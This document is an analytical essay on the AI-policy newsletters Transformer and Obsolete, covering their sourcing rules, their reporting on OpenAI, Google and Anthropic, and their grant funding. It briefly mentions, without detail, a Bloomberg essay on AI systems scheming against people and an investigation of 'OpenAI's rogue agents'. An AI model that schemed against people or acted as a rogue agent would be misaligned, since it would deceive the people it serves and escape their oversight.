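People who speak on the record can't approve their quotes, though they can talk off the record first and then discuss which passages to release. Reporters may go back to a source to check a technical detail, but they accept only factual changes and never send out drafts. For confidential contact, Transformer lists four journalists' usernames for Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It asks sources to write from a personal device, not a work one, and warns that no method is completely secure. When it corrects an article, it states what changed and when, except for trivial fixes such as typos.

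Obsolete's menu has no comparable page, so a source has to ask Lovely about terms. Lovely is also the only person at the newsletter who can judge an anonymous source. In a newsroom, an editor can ask who the source is, what they could have seen, and whether they hold a grudge. Solo writers can get some of this help elsewhere, and Lovely uses outside editors. Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter on the business of AI, invites leaks through Signal and had the Financial Times verify the most important documents he received. But a solo writer still has to find legal advice and decide alone when a story is ready, often while other outlets are pursuing it.

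### Departures from OpenAI

Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, most recently as senior adviser on AGI readiness. Obsolete's *End of an Era* relied almost entirely on a long Substack post and a message to colleagues, both of which Brundage had made public. Lovely noticed from the message that OpenAI was also breaking up Brundage's team, sending its economists to the new chief economist and everyone else to other groups.

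Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. Lovely quoted this, along with Brundage's qualification that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree and that being unready now is different from being off track. Brundage said he left because he wanted more independence and found the company's limits on publishing "too much".

Lovely suspected other motives. One was OpenAI's plan to change its legal form, because Brundage had written in 2019 that its nonprofit status was part of what attracted him. But in the same passage Brundage said he had come around to the for-profit arm. Lovely also suggested that Brundage might be holding back criticism so as not to discourage other safety-minded people from joining. This theory is almost impossible to test, because it counts a friendly farewell as a possible sign of serious worry, and an angry one would have counted too.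 To Lovely's credit, the article includes Brundage's whole message, which readers can compare with the theory. (Lovely had the AI model Claude transcribe it from screenshots, and told readers so.)

The article contains one uncorrected error. It cites Fortune as reporting that more than half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left within a few months, but Fortune (2024) gave the figure as "around half" when it covered Brundage's exit the next day. The difference is small, but Lovely had just written that OpenAI had lost "the majority" of its most safety-conscious employees.

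Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, later resigned and told colleagues that Brundage's exit had prompted the decision, according to Futurism. This is better evidence that the team's end mattered to staff.

Richard Ngo, a governance researcher who had worked under Brundage, left three weeks after him. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* put the most critical line of Ngo's message under the headline. After the events of the previous year, Ngo wrote, it was "harder for me to trust" that the job would do the world any good. Further down, Hashim reported that Ngo had other reasons too and had enjoyed working there. Ngo's own wording was stronger: Data Center Dynamics quoted him saying there was "no single main driver" of the decision. That statement belonged near the top of Hashim's article.

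Hashim listed twelve other safety-minded people who had left OpenAI, but gave a reason for only one of them, Jan Leike, who had complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Hashim also named four senior people who had left but did not work on safety, and took their departures as a sign of wider trouble. They could equally reflect high turnover throughout the company, which would make the safety departures weaker evidence of a safety problem.

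Obsolete did more reporting of its own in April 2025, when Joaquin Quiñonero Candela gave up leading OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks such as help with making biological weapons. Candela had become an intern three weeks earlier on an OpenAI team that applied AI to health care, and wanted to write code again. OpenAI had not announced the change, and Lovely learned of it from a LinkedIn post. When he asked the company about it, a spokesperson said that a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, now oversaw all safety governance, and named its chair, Sandhini Agarwal, who had led it for two months. OpenAI's new rulebook for managing catastrophic risk, published that day, describes the group's role but doesn't name its members, so Lovely's question produced information that the public did not have.

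Two unnamed former employees added criticism, one writing that safety procedures were so "siloed" that staff could not tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept its word. This is useful testimony about how the company worked, but neither person addressed why Candela moved. "Steps Down Abruptly" in the headline is also a little strong for someone who changed jobs inside the company and, according to the spokesperson, would probably stay involved in preparedness. Obsolete's request for comment is unlikely to have forced out the new rulebook, which Candela and others had taken some time to prepare, but some readers will infer that it did because Lovely mentioned that the rulebook appeared shortly afterwards.

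When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026, Gizmodo joked that a head of safety at OpenAI "is pretty much always leaving". None of these articles compares turnover among OpenAI's safety staff with turnover in its other departments or at other labs, so they don't show whether safety staff leave unusually often.

### Google's contract with the Pentagon

Google agreed in late April 2026 to let the US Department of Defense use its AI models on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose". The Decoder credited The Information with the news, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed the agreement through its own source. Transformer had no exclusive on the contract, but Celia Ford's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, published there on 30 April, reported how the deal looked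 from inside Google.

An unnamed Google DeepMind researcher said that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon and had asked staff to trust them. Employees then learned of the signing from news stories shared in group chats. The closest thing to an announcement was a note in a routine internal newsletter, in which Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, supported the "consensus" on lawful use but did not mention a deal.

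The article's most damaging claim, about managers' assurances, depends on a single anonymous person. Ford called the deal "a complete surprise" to employees, but more than 600 of them had just signed a letter against the negotiations. One of the critics she quoted, the DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, wrote that he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this", according to Fortune (2026). Many employees evidently feared a deal, but they were surprised that managers signed one without telling them.

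Ford's account of the contract's wording was better supported. Under the contract, the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI explained that "should not", unlike "shall not", creates no enforceable duty. Bullock added that Google apparently had to remove technical safeguards that interfered with a lawful purpose, whereas OpenAI claimed to have kept its own. This difference is hard to reconcile with Ford's opening, which describes Google's terms as "the same" as OpenAI's. Axios also described Google's terms as reportedly more permissive.

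Two DeepMind researchers criticized the contract under their own names, so the article depends less on its anonymous source. It does not include Google's side, and Ford mentioned a "lack of comment from Google management" without saying whether Transformer had asked for comment. Transformer's rules require it to put criticism to the company before publication, and the article could have confirmed in a sentence that it had done so.

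### Anthropic's promise to define the next danger

Lovely's most important story about a broken promise, "Exclusive: Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments", appeared on 22 May 2025. It compares two versions of the same company policy.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorts AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic classed its models at the time as ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could, among other things, substantially help someone obtain or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The company also wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Such a promise is meant to make a developer decide how to recognize the next level of danger before it can build models that reach it.

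On the day of Lovely's article, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards switched on. These included stronger protection against theft and automatic filters for questions about weapons. Anthropic called the safeguards a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Lovely checked the then-current version of the policy, dated 14 May, and reported in Obsolete that it did not publicly define ASL-4.

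A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Under a revision in October 2024, the levels now referred to sets of safeguards, and the company no longer had to define future ones in advance. Lovely asked what a commitment was worth if the company could change it. The spokesperson objected that changes had to go through a process that required the board's approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to hold itself accountable.

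Anthropic gave a better answer after publication, saying that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely added this and replied that the 2023 promise was more specific, because it also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model getting close to a threshold, and the new policy had none for ASL-4. Lovely also clarified that a marked-up comparison on Anthropic's website discussed the change, although the main list of versions didn't mention it.

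"Backpedalling" is a fair description, because Anthropic had promised a definition with tests by the time it reached ASL-3 and had only general thresholds by then. But the company did not violate the policy in force, because it had replaced the promise seven months earlier. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Lovely reposted the article, questioned whether Anthropic had broken even the original promise, since it had never determined that Claude Opus 4 really was an ASL-3 model. This defense is too legalistic, because if a model is dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, the company has just as much reason to prepare for ASL-4.

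The word "quietly" is harder to defend, since anyone who opened the comparison could read about the change. But few people would open it, and Lovely's suggestion that Anthropic should flag important changes more clearly is reasonable.

Lovely handled the update fairly well, adding a note at the top to explain what had changed. But the original claim that the policy "doesn't publicly define ASL-4" is still there, several paragraphs above the response that contradicts it. A proper correction would have changed that claim.

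The exclusive had two other weaknesses. Lovely wrote that the Long-Term Benefit Trust appeared to have missed a deadline to appoint three of Anthropic's five directors. The evidence was that the company's website listed only four directors, which doesn't show how many of them the trust had chosen, and Anthropic had not yet answered a follow-up question when the article went out. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic had weakened its security requirements about a week before the release, and Lovely agreed that this was a more significant retreat than the one the exclusive had led with.

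Later events supported its broader warning. A senior safety researcher at a leading lab had told Lovely in February 2024 that voluntary commitments work until competition takes over as AI nears human level. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its 2023 policy, which was to stop training and withhold models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Futurism quoted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that Anthropic had focused too much on distant catastrophes from the start and was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

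### A "business-ending" lawsuit

Two months after the exclusive, Lovely made a prediction about Anthropic that is easier to check. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training AI on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that downloading and keeping millions of pirated ones was not. In July he let the authors sue Anthropic as a class. US copyright law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, so the total depended heavily on how many books the class covered.

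Lovely's Obsolete article *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* quotes law professor Ed Lee in its title. Lovely estimated that the minimum award would be $1.5 billion if two million of five million books qualified, and that the award would reach $750 billion if all five million qualified at the maximum rate. Lovely added that no jury would award $750 billion, that judges often cut huge awards drastically, and that Anthropic's lawyers had a reason to exaggerate the danger when they asked the judge to pause the case.

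Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, coincidentally the same as Lovely's low estimate. The settlement covered about 500,000 books at roughly $3,000 each, whereas Lovely had assumed four times as many books at a quarter of the amount per book. For 500,000 books, the legal range of damages was $375 million to $75 billion. Even the middle of that range might have ruined Anthropic, which had raised $17.2 billion, much of it as cloud computing credit.

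The settlement did not come close to ruining Anthropic. A judge gave it final approval on 20 July 2026, according to *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the authors' law firms. By September 2026 two music publishers, Sony and Warner, were suing Anthropic over song lyrics. Fortune (2026) reported that they argued in their complaint that the company treated the $1.5 billion as "just the cost of doing business" and was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion. Plaintiffs who want large damages have a reason to describe the earlier payment as trivial. Lovely had pointed to a similar lawsuit by music publishers as a further risk, and that part of the warning has held up.

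"Potentially" makes the headline defensible, because nobody can know what a jury would have done. The flat statement that Anthropic was "facing an existential threat" is harder to defend, since Lovely admits near the end of the article that a company-killing penalty "may be unlikely". Three days later, Nolan (2025) used the same phrase in Fortune, in *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in ‘business-ending’ damages*. Transformer's *Anthropic’s piracy could make its copyright battle existential* was just as dramatic. A reader who saw only the three headlines would have expected a much worse result.

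Lovely later added the settlement to the top of the article, along with a comparison to the largest copyright jury verdict, $1 billion, which a higher court had overturned. An earlier note mentions only "additional context" and clarified details. Unlike the note on the May exclusive, it doesn't specify what changed.

### OpenAI's leaked accounts

On 15 June 2026 Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025. The company was preparing to go public, but its accounts were still secret. Zitron had told readers to expect a story that would "possibly burst the AI bubble". His newsletter has 80,000 subscribers, according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, and most of them know him for arguing that generative AI can't make money.

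The table shows the main figures, in billions of dollars, from *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |
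| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Net loss attributed to OpenAI | 5.09 | 38.53 |

Zitron's headline uses the last row, which is the least informative. The 2025 figure includes a $41.55 billion accounting loss, recorded because investors' rights in OpenAI became more valuable before it changed its legal form. OpenAI paid out no cash for this loss. Zitron reported the item but kept the total in the headline. He was also puzzled that OpenAI had "removed" billions in losses attributed to "noncontrolling" interests. Companies ordinarily assign part of a group's loss to outside investors in its subsidiaries this way, and doing so doesn't remove any costs.

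According to *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a blog post that praised the scoop and criticized Zitron's conclusions, the Financial Times's source put OpenAI's loss at a more favorable $8 billion without the charge. That number leaves out the outside investors' share of the losses. The operating loss is a better guide to the business than either $38.5 billion or $8 billion. It more than doubled, although the blog post describes it as shrinking. It fell only relative to revenue, from about 237 percent to 160 percent.

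Zitron called the losses "astronomical" and wrote that he didn't see how OpenAI could become sustainable. His article doesn't include a response from the company or mention asking for one. OpenAI declined to comment on the leak, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026).

Lovely answered within days. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* focused on gross margin. Zitron had argued for years that AI companies lose money on their customers, and in November 2025 he had said that OpenAI spent two or three times its revenue on inference alone (running its models for users). If that were true, growth would only speed up bankruptcy. But OpenAI's revenue was well above its cost of revenue in both years, and the margin was improving, so it could in principle grow until it covered its fixed costs. Lovely did not claim that OpenAI would do so,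 and noted that it expected to lose $115 billion first, nearly four times Uber's record.

Lovely is clearly right about Zitron's earlier claim on inference. Twice OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be $26 billion, but all its costs outside research came to only $14.8 billion, or 1.1 times revenue, and much of that was marketing and administration. The accounts also contradict what Zitron wrote in April 2026, when he doubted that OpenAI had made $13 billion in 2025 and suggested that it was misleading investors. He deserves credit for publishing the documents that proved him wrong, though he doesn't mention in his article that they did.

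Readers of Obsolete objected that OpenAI might be hiding the cost of serving free users in its marketing budget. Lovely replied in the comments by citing a report from The Information that OpenAI includes this cost in its cost of revenue. Zitron's own figures support the reply. OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main supplier of computing, $17.2 billion in 2025 and booked only $527 million of it under sales and marketing. Moving that amount into cost of revenue would lower the gross margin from 43 to 39 percent. OpenAI may have booked bills from other suppliers differently. If its entire marketing budget were a cost of serving users, OpenAI would have roughly broken even on serving them in both years.

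Outside estimates of the margin are lower but still positive. PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data to investors, put it at 33 percent after counting about $2.9 billion spent on free users. But Lovely went too far by writing that the data "shows definitively" that ChatGPT earns far more than it costs to serve. The accounts cover the whole company, including what it sells to software developers, and an average can hide heavy users who cost more than their subscriptions bring in.

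Several readers raised a harder objection, arguing that training is a running cost. A new model may lead the market for only a few months, so OpenAI has to keep training successors or lose its customers. Lovely called this a change of subject, since Zitron's original claim was about the cost of serving customers. That is true, but the objection matters more than the original claim for judging whether OpenAI will survive. With research added to the cost of revenue, OpenAI spent $2.83 for every dollar it took in during 2024, and $2.04 in 2025.

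Lovely pointed out that revenue was growing faster than costs, and the accounts show that revenue rose 3.5 times and total costs 2.7 times. One reader answered that Lovely had given no reason why this should continue when the need for research never ends. Two years of accounts can't settle whether it will continue. OpenAI's forecast has since worsened. According to Sacra, which researches private companies, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, more than twice the sum Lovely had cited in June.

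## Paying for the reporting

Transformer and Obsolete are both free, so anyone in a legislature or a lab can read their reporting. Foundations pay for Transformer, and Lovely earns money outside Obsolete from a residency, magazine articles and a book. The writers therefore have to satisfy people other than their readers to stay in business.

### Transformer's grants

Transformer names Coefficient Giving as its main funder. It takes no advertising or sponsorship, doesn't sell space for opinion pieces, and pays its own way to corporate events. Its staff may not own shares in the companies they cover or in funds that specialize in AI. These rules protect the reporting, but they rule out most of the ways a trade newsletter earns money, so Transformer depends almost entirely on grants.

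Transformer's share of that money isn't public. The grants have gone to its publisher, the Tarbell Center, which also runs fellowships and makes grants of its own. Manifund records $25,993,457 in gifts to Tarbell from 11 funders between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million of this, or 89 percent, in five grants. Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, gave another $2.1 million, including $807,000 in September 2026. The seven smallest donors gave less than $40,000 combined.

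The total is a minimum because Manifund's record omits several donors, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, that are listed in the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects. But Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 80 percent only if the missing donors had given $2.9 million, as much as the other ten recorded donors gave in five years.

Marcus Abramovitch, one of the small donors, disliked Tarbell's efforts to raise money from anyone except its main funder, calling them a kind of "tragedy of the commons". He also worried that Tarbell was trying to grow too fast. His objection to the fundraising makes sense for a donor who wants small gifts to go where no large foundation will pay, but it is bad advice for a newsroom, which is safer with several funders than with one.

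Tarbell also acted as the employer of Transformer's staff. According to Transformer's April 2026 advertisement for a head of audience, Tarbell handled recruitment and paid 95 percent of health insurance premiums for staff in the United States. Staff had offices in London and San Francisco, up to 5 percent of salary toward a pension, and $5,000 a year for training. Transformer has advertised at least four jobs since 2025, including the one Irwin took, which it advertised in *We're hiring a policy reporter*.

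| Job | When advertised | Salary range |
|---|---|---|
| Managing editor | April 2025 | $100,000–$145,000 |
| Reporter | April 2025 | $65,000–$90,000 |
| Senior policy reporter | Late 2025 | $90,000–$120,000 |
| Head of audience | April 2026 | $92,000–$128,000 |

The actual salaries of the people in these jobs aren't public, and neither is Hashim's. Transformer offered more to exceptional candidates in several of the advertisements.

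### Leaving the Tarbell Center

Transformer announced on 23 October 2026 that it would become an independent organization. In *The cyberpocalypse is here*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) thanked Tarbell for "incubating" the newsletter and mentioned "ambitious 2027 and 2028 growth plans". They also asked foundation staff who wanted to support the reporting to get in touch. The request went to the whole mailing list, but they did not ask readers for money. They did not give a budget, a date for the separation or the name of any funder who had agreed to support the new organization.

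The separation therefore seems to change who receives the grants more than where the money comes from. Transformer will have to arrange its own payroll, insurance and legal help, which cost more per person in a small organization than in a large one. It will also compete with its former publisher for donors. However, it can appeal directly to foundations that want to fund policy reporting but not Tarbell's other programs, and donors will be able to see exactly what their gifts pay for.

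Less than three weeks earlier, Tarbell had announced a program that might help pay for an independent Transformer. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reports that Tarbell plans to give news organizations at least $10 million by the end of 2027. The grants can pay for series, new teams at existing outlets, or new ventures, and the newsrooms make all editorial decisions. Tarbell's priorities include accountability reporting on frontier labs, AI policy, and investigations of lobbying and campaign finance, which cover most of what Transformer does. Applications for the first round close on 11 December 2026. It isn't public whether Transformer has applied.

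The sum is large for Tarbell, at 38 percent of all the income Manifund has recorded since 2022. The first two grants, both connected with National Public Radio (NPR), total $730,000. NPR's Power and Influence desk gets $250,000 to expand its coverage of AI in politics. The other $480,000 goes to Machine Gods, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, the former hosts of the technology podcast Hard Fork, make with NPR. Newton also founded the subscription newsletter Platformer. The podcast is a separate project and free to its audience, so the grant doesn't mean that Platformer's model failed. It does suggest that even journalists with a large following look for grants when they want to give their work away.

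### What grants and fellowships require

Tarbell's institutional grants suit organizations, so an individual writer is more likely to apply for one of its reporting grants, which range from $1,000 to $20,000. These can cover any cost of a story, including the journalist's time, and both freelancers and staff reporters can apply (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). The drawback for a newsletter is that the grants are for reporting "published in established outlets", according to *DEADLINE*, the announcement posted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. A solo writer would probably have to give the story to a magazine, which might improve it and bring it more readers, but the newsletter would lose its exclusive.

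Tarbell's fellowship pays much better and takes up a whole year. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows, who need at least seven years of experience, earn $115,000 to $135,000. In 2024 the maximum was $50,000. Fellows spend three months in full-time training, with graded assignments, and then nine months as reporters in a partner newsroom. They could probably write a newsletter like Obsolete only outside working hours.

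A residency gives a writer much more freedom. In a 2024 recruitment post, Tarbell described its residencies as funding for senior writers to pursue long investigations, try out "entrepreneurial projects" or learn about AI. Hashim was one of its first two residents. Starting a newsletter fits that description well, though Tarbell didn't specify in the post what Hashim's residency paid for or how much it was worth.

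Other funders set different conditions. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism worldwide, gives its AI fellows up to $25,000 each over ten months (*As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*). The nine fellows for 2026–27 must write up their methods so that other reporters can use them. For the first time, they must also carry out an "impact plan", which means deciding at the outset who could use their findings and then taking the findings to those people. This is a sensible way to get reporting to the people it concerns, but some reporters will feel it brings them too close to campaigning.

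The Pulitzer Center's money isn't enough to live on in Washington or San Francisco. It works out to $30,000 a year, less than half the lowest salary Transformer advertised for a reporter. The center may also be a poor fit for writers who focus on catastrophic risk, since it accuses Big Tech of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and emphasizes AI's current effects.

### How Lovely pays for Obsolete

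Reletter, a database for people who want to advertise in newsletters, lists *Obsolete* as having "only free issues". It also lists the newsletter as weekly, which gaps in the archive contradict. The page explains how to approach *Obsolete* about sponsorship, but this looks like standard text and isn't evidence that Lovely sells advertising. Free issues don't rule out voluntary payments, because Substack, which hosts both newsletters, lets writers accept paid subscriptions without locking any articles. Whether Lovely receives such payments, and how much, isn't public.

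Lovely's biography there includes the title of Reporter in Residence at the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam. The biography names no other institutional supporter, and the value of the residency isn't public. Residencies usually pay for a period of work, not a particular article. That makes them especially useful for reporting like Lovely's on OpenAI's restructuring, because nobody could have known in advance which of the company's legal papers would contain a story.

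Magazine work is harder to combine with that sort of reading. A magazine normally pays only for articles it has agreed to publish, so a freelancer isn't paid for pursuing leads that don't produce one. Lovely has written for TIME and MIT Technology Review, and in August 2025 he wrote an essay for Bloomberg about AI systems that scheme against people. The fees aren't public. A newsletter may help its author sell such articles by showing editors what the author knows.

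The book probably hurt Obsolete more than anything else did. Publishers usually pay nonfiction writers part of an advance before the book is written, and the writer must then deliver a manuscript by a fixed date. In the post of 28 October 2025 on OpenAI's settlement, Lovely told readers that it interrupted "frantic book writing" and that "irregularly scheduled programming" would resume after a deadline on 21 November. Regular posts did not resume until April 2026, when Lovely opened preorders. Neither the size of any advance nor the book's sales are public. The book took up Lovely's time just as OpenAI began operating under its new structure, the subject Lovely knew best.

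Obsolete could replace all this with subscriptions only if it had a large audience. To pay Lovely $77,500 a year before tax, the middle of the range that Transformer offered a reporter in 2025, it would need 891 readers paying $100 a year, since about 13 percent would go to Substack and the card processor. Alternatively, Lovely would need four of Tarbell's largest reporting grants every year, each for a story that would probably have to appear somewhere else.

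### What readers would have to pay

The same calculation is much less favorable for a newsroom. At an average salary of $110,000, Transformer's four journalists would cost $440,000 a year, and another 20 percent for everything else would bring the total to $528,000. Transformer has not published its budget, so these figures are illustrative, but the average salary is realistic. The midpoints of the salary ranges for the three advertised newsroom jobs add up to $305,000, which would leave $135,000 for the editor.

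The allowance of $22,000 per person for other costs is probably too low. For an American employee on $110,000, it has to cover $8,415 in payroll tax and another $10,500 for the full pension contribution and training budget. That leaves about $3,000 for health insurance, office space, lawyers, travel and freelancers. The real budget is therefore likely to be higher than $528,000, unless salaries are lower than advertised.

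A $100 subscription brings in about $87 after fees, so Transformer would need about 6,070 paying readers, or 55 percent of the 11,000 subscribers it had in April, to cover the $528,000. Newcomer, a newsletter about startups and venture capital, is a more realistic guide to how many would pay. In January 2024 it had more than 75,000 free subscribers and more than 2,000 paid ones, according to an Axios report quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*. So about 2.6 percent of its readers were paying, at $200 a year. The table applies that rate to lists of different sizes.

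| Case | Subscribers | Price | Paying readers | Income after fees | Share of $528,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer's list in April 2026 | 11,000 | $100 | 286 | $25,000 | 5% |
| The same list at Newcomer's price | 11,000 | $200 | 286 | $50,000 | 9% |
| Transformer's goal for the end of 2026, at Newcomer's price | 20,000 | $200 | 520 | $90,000 | 17% |
| A list as large as Newcomer's in 2024 | 77,000 | $200 | 2,000 | $348,000 | 66% |
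| List needed to cover the budget at $100 | 233,000 | $100 | 6,070 | $528,000 | 100% |

The rate is nearly three years old and comes from one newsletter. Newcomer's readers include investors, who can often charge a subscription to their firms, so Transformer might do worse. It might do better because its list is small and specialized. But even if one reader in ten paid $100, Transformer would earn only about $96,000, less than the average cost of one employee.

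In the fourth row, perhaps the most discouraging, subscriptions would leave a third of the budget uncovered even with seven times as many readers as Transformer had in April and at twice the price. Even Newcomer, which has thousands of paying readers, now appears among the partner newsrooms on Tarbell's fellowship page, which gives it access to reporters whose salaries Tarbell pays. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes a case in which NBC disclosed this arrangement for one fellow.

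### Keeping the reporting free for officials

A paywall would also defeat much of Transformer's purpose, which is to inform decision-makers. A senator's adviser may spend two minutes reading a free email about an AI bill but never get around to asking the office to pay for a subscription. Losing that reader would cost Transformer at most $87 in income, but the lost influence would matter much more.

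Transformer could give officials free access and charge companies and lobbyists a high price, as some specialist policy publications do. To cover its budget with 286 customers, it would have to charge each about $2,100 a year. The customers most likely to pay that much are the labs and the firms that lobby for them, so Transformer would depend on the companies it investigates. They would also expect different coverage, because a lobbyist needs prompt and complete updates on every relevant bill and has little use for an investigation into who paid for an advertising campaign two years ago.

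Advertising would keep the newsletter free for everyone. If Transformer sent 50 weekly editions a year, each would have to bring in $10,560, or $960 for every thousand people on the April list. That rate would be extremely high for most newsletters, though some advertisers will pay a lot to reach people who write laws. The most likely advertisers are again AI companies and the political groups they fund. Transformer's policy is that it "currently" takes no advertising, so the new organization could start running ads without breaking a promise.

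Grants can cover the budget much more easily than subscriptions can. Tallinn's September 2026 gift to Tarbell would fund the illustrative newsroom for about 18 months. Transformer would need 32 years to earn that amount from subscriptions at the rate in the first row of the table. Poynter's *Nonprofit news* page cites an April 2026 report which found that most nonprofit newsrooms get much of their funding from philanthropy and only limited revenue from subscriptions, advertising and memberships.

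Grants also allow Transformer to spend money on finding more free readers. It pays for advertising on LinkedIn, and it wanted the head of audience to manage those campaigns and consider other platforms. At $110,000 plus 20 percent, that job would raise the illustrative budget to $660,000. A business funded by subscriptions would have to recover this cost from the new readers, but a foundation may consider each additional congressional aide on the list a good result in itself.

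The main financial danger for a newsroom is losing most of its income at once. A newsletter with 286 subscribers loses little income if ten of them cancel, but if a foundation that supplies most of the budget decides to fund something else, the editor may have to lay off reporters within months, even if the foundation has never objected to a story.

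## Ties to funders and the AI safety community

When Transformer asked Nathan Leamer about payments from one of his political projects, he answered that the newsletter and its staff had ties to organizations on an "ideological crusade". His answer didn't explain the payments, but the ties are real. It is harder to establish whether they have distorted the reporting, because a foundation can influence a newsletter without contacting the editor, by funding one who already shares its concerns.

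### The documented ties

Hashim has the closest personal connection. As head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, he managed press relations for one of the movement's main organizations. Transformer also lists him on the Tarbell Center's leadership team. In 2024 he told Filan that he was Tarbell's grants director and a journalist in residence there, so he helped run a program that paid other reporters while publishing his own newsletter. When Filan remarked that Tarbell was an unusual name for a group in "the EA artificial intelligence space", Hashim explained that it honored Ida Tarbell, the journalist who investigated Standard Oil, and didn't dispute the description of the group. His role at Tarbell will presumably end with the separation.

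Transformer's funders also pay for some of the research and advocacy that the newsletter covers, and two of them have invested in Anthropic.

| Funder | Link to Transformer | Other interests in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Main funder | Finances AI safety research, including a $36.6 million grant to Redwood Research |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Source, with his wife, Cari Tuna, of most of Coefficient Giving's money | Invested in Anthropic in 2021 |
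| Jaan Tallinn | Second-largest recorded donor to Tarbell | Led Anthropic's 2021 funding round and joined the next one |
| Future of Life Institute | Donor to Tarbell | Campaigns on the risks of AI |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donor to Tarbell | Advises wealthy people on gifts to AI safety projects |

MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021) lists Moskovitz among the other investors, and the EA Forum page on Anthropic includes Tallinn in the $580 million round that followed. These investments are old, and neither record shows whether the two men have since sold or given away their shares. If they kept them, they have gained a great deal, since Anthropic was worth $380 billion by February 2026.

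Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* called the foundation "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and predicted that it would be one of two main channels for AI company shareholders' donations. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* quoted the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, as saying "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," but argued that independent scrutiny of the labs was coming to depend on the labs' own share prices.

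The same could happen to Transformer. Tarbell accepts no money from companies that develop frontier AI and, at present, none from their employees. But an Anthropic employee could give to one of Coefficient Giving's funds, and the foundation could then make a grant to a newsroom. Tarbell's policy doesn't clearly cover such indirect funding and won't bind Transformer once it leaves Tarbell, so the newsletter will need its own rule.

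Longview is missing from Manifund's incomplete list of Tarbell's donors, and readers know of the link because Transformer disclosed it.

Lovely's ties are weaker. He reposts some Obsolete stories on the Effective Altruism Forum, but this doesn't prove loyalty. Anyone can post there, and the forum's readers have challenged his reporting. His biography lists the Omidyar Network as his supporter and none of the funders in the table. His opinions are much easier to document than his connections. He has argued in Obsolete that people should stop their own obsolescence, and he has written a book about how to do it. These published views are enough for a reader to predict which side he will take on an AI bill.

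### How a tie could affect a story

Editors have the most freedom when choosing stories. Hashim told Filan that Tarbell wanted a community of journalists who would cover AI "with the seriousness we think it deserves", and that there were many good reasons to believe the companies would succeed in building AGI. An editor with these beliefs will assign more articles on catastrophic risk and fewer on, say, software that screens job applicants, even if no funder asks for this.

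Ties also affect who will talk to a reporter. Hashim gave that interview at a workshop for AI alignment researchers, where he had been meeting technical people and learning about their work. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who gave Tarbell $10,000, wrote on Manifund that journalists from its program had often contacted him for articles. He found that they made fewer factual errors than most reporters and asked critical questions. His testimony about their accuracy is useful, although he is a donor. It also shows how easily these reporters can talk to safety researchers. Andreessen Horowitz, by contrast, didn't answer Hashim and Lovely's questions about SB 1047. Reporters who get no reply have to learn that side's reasoning from press releases.

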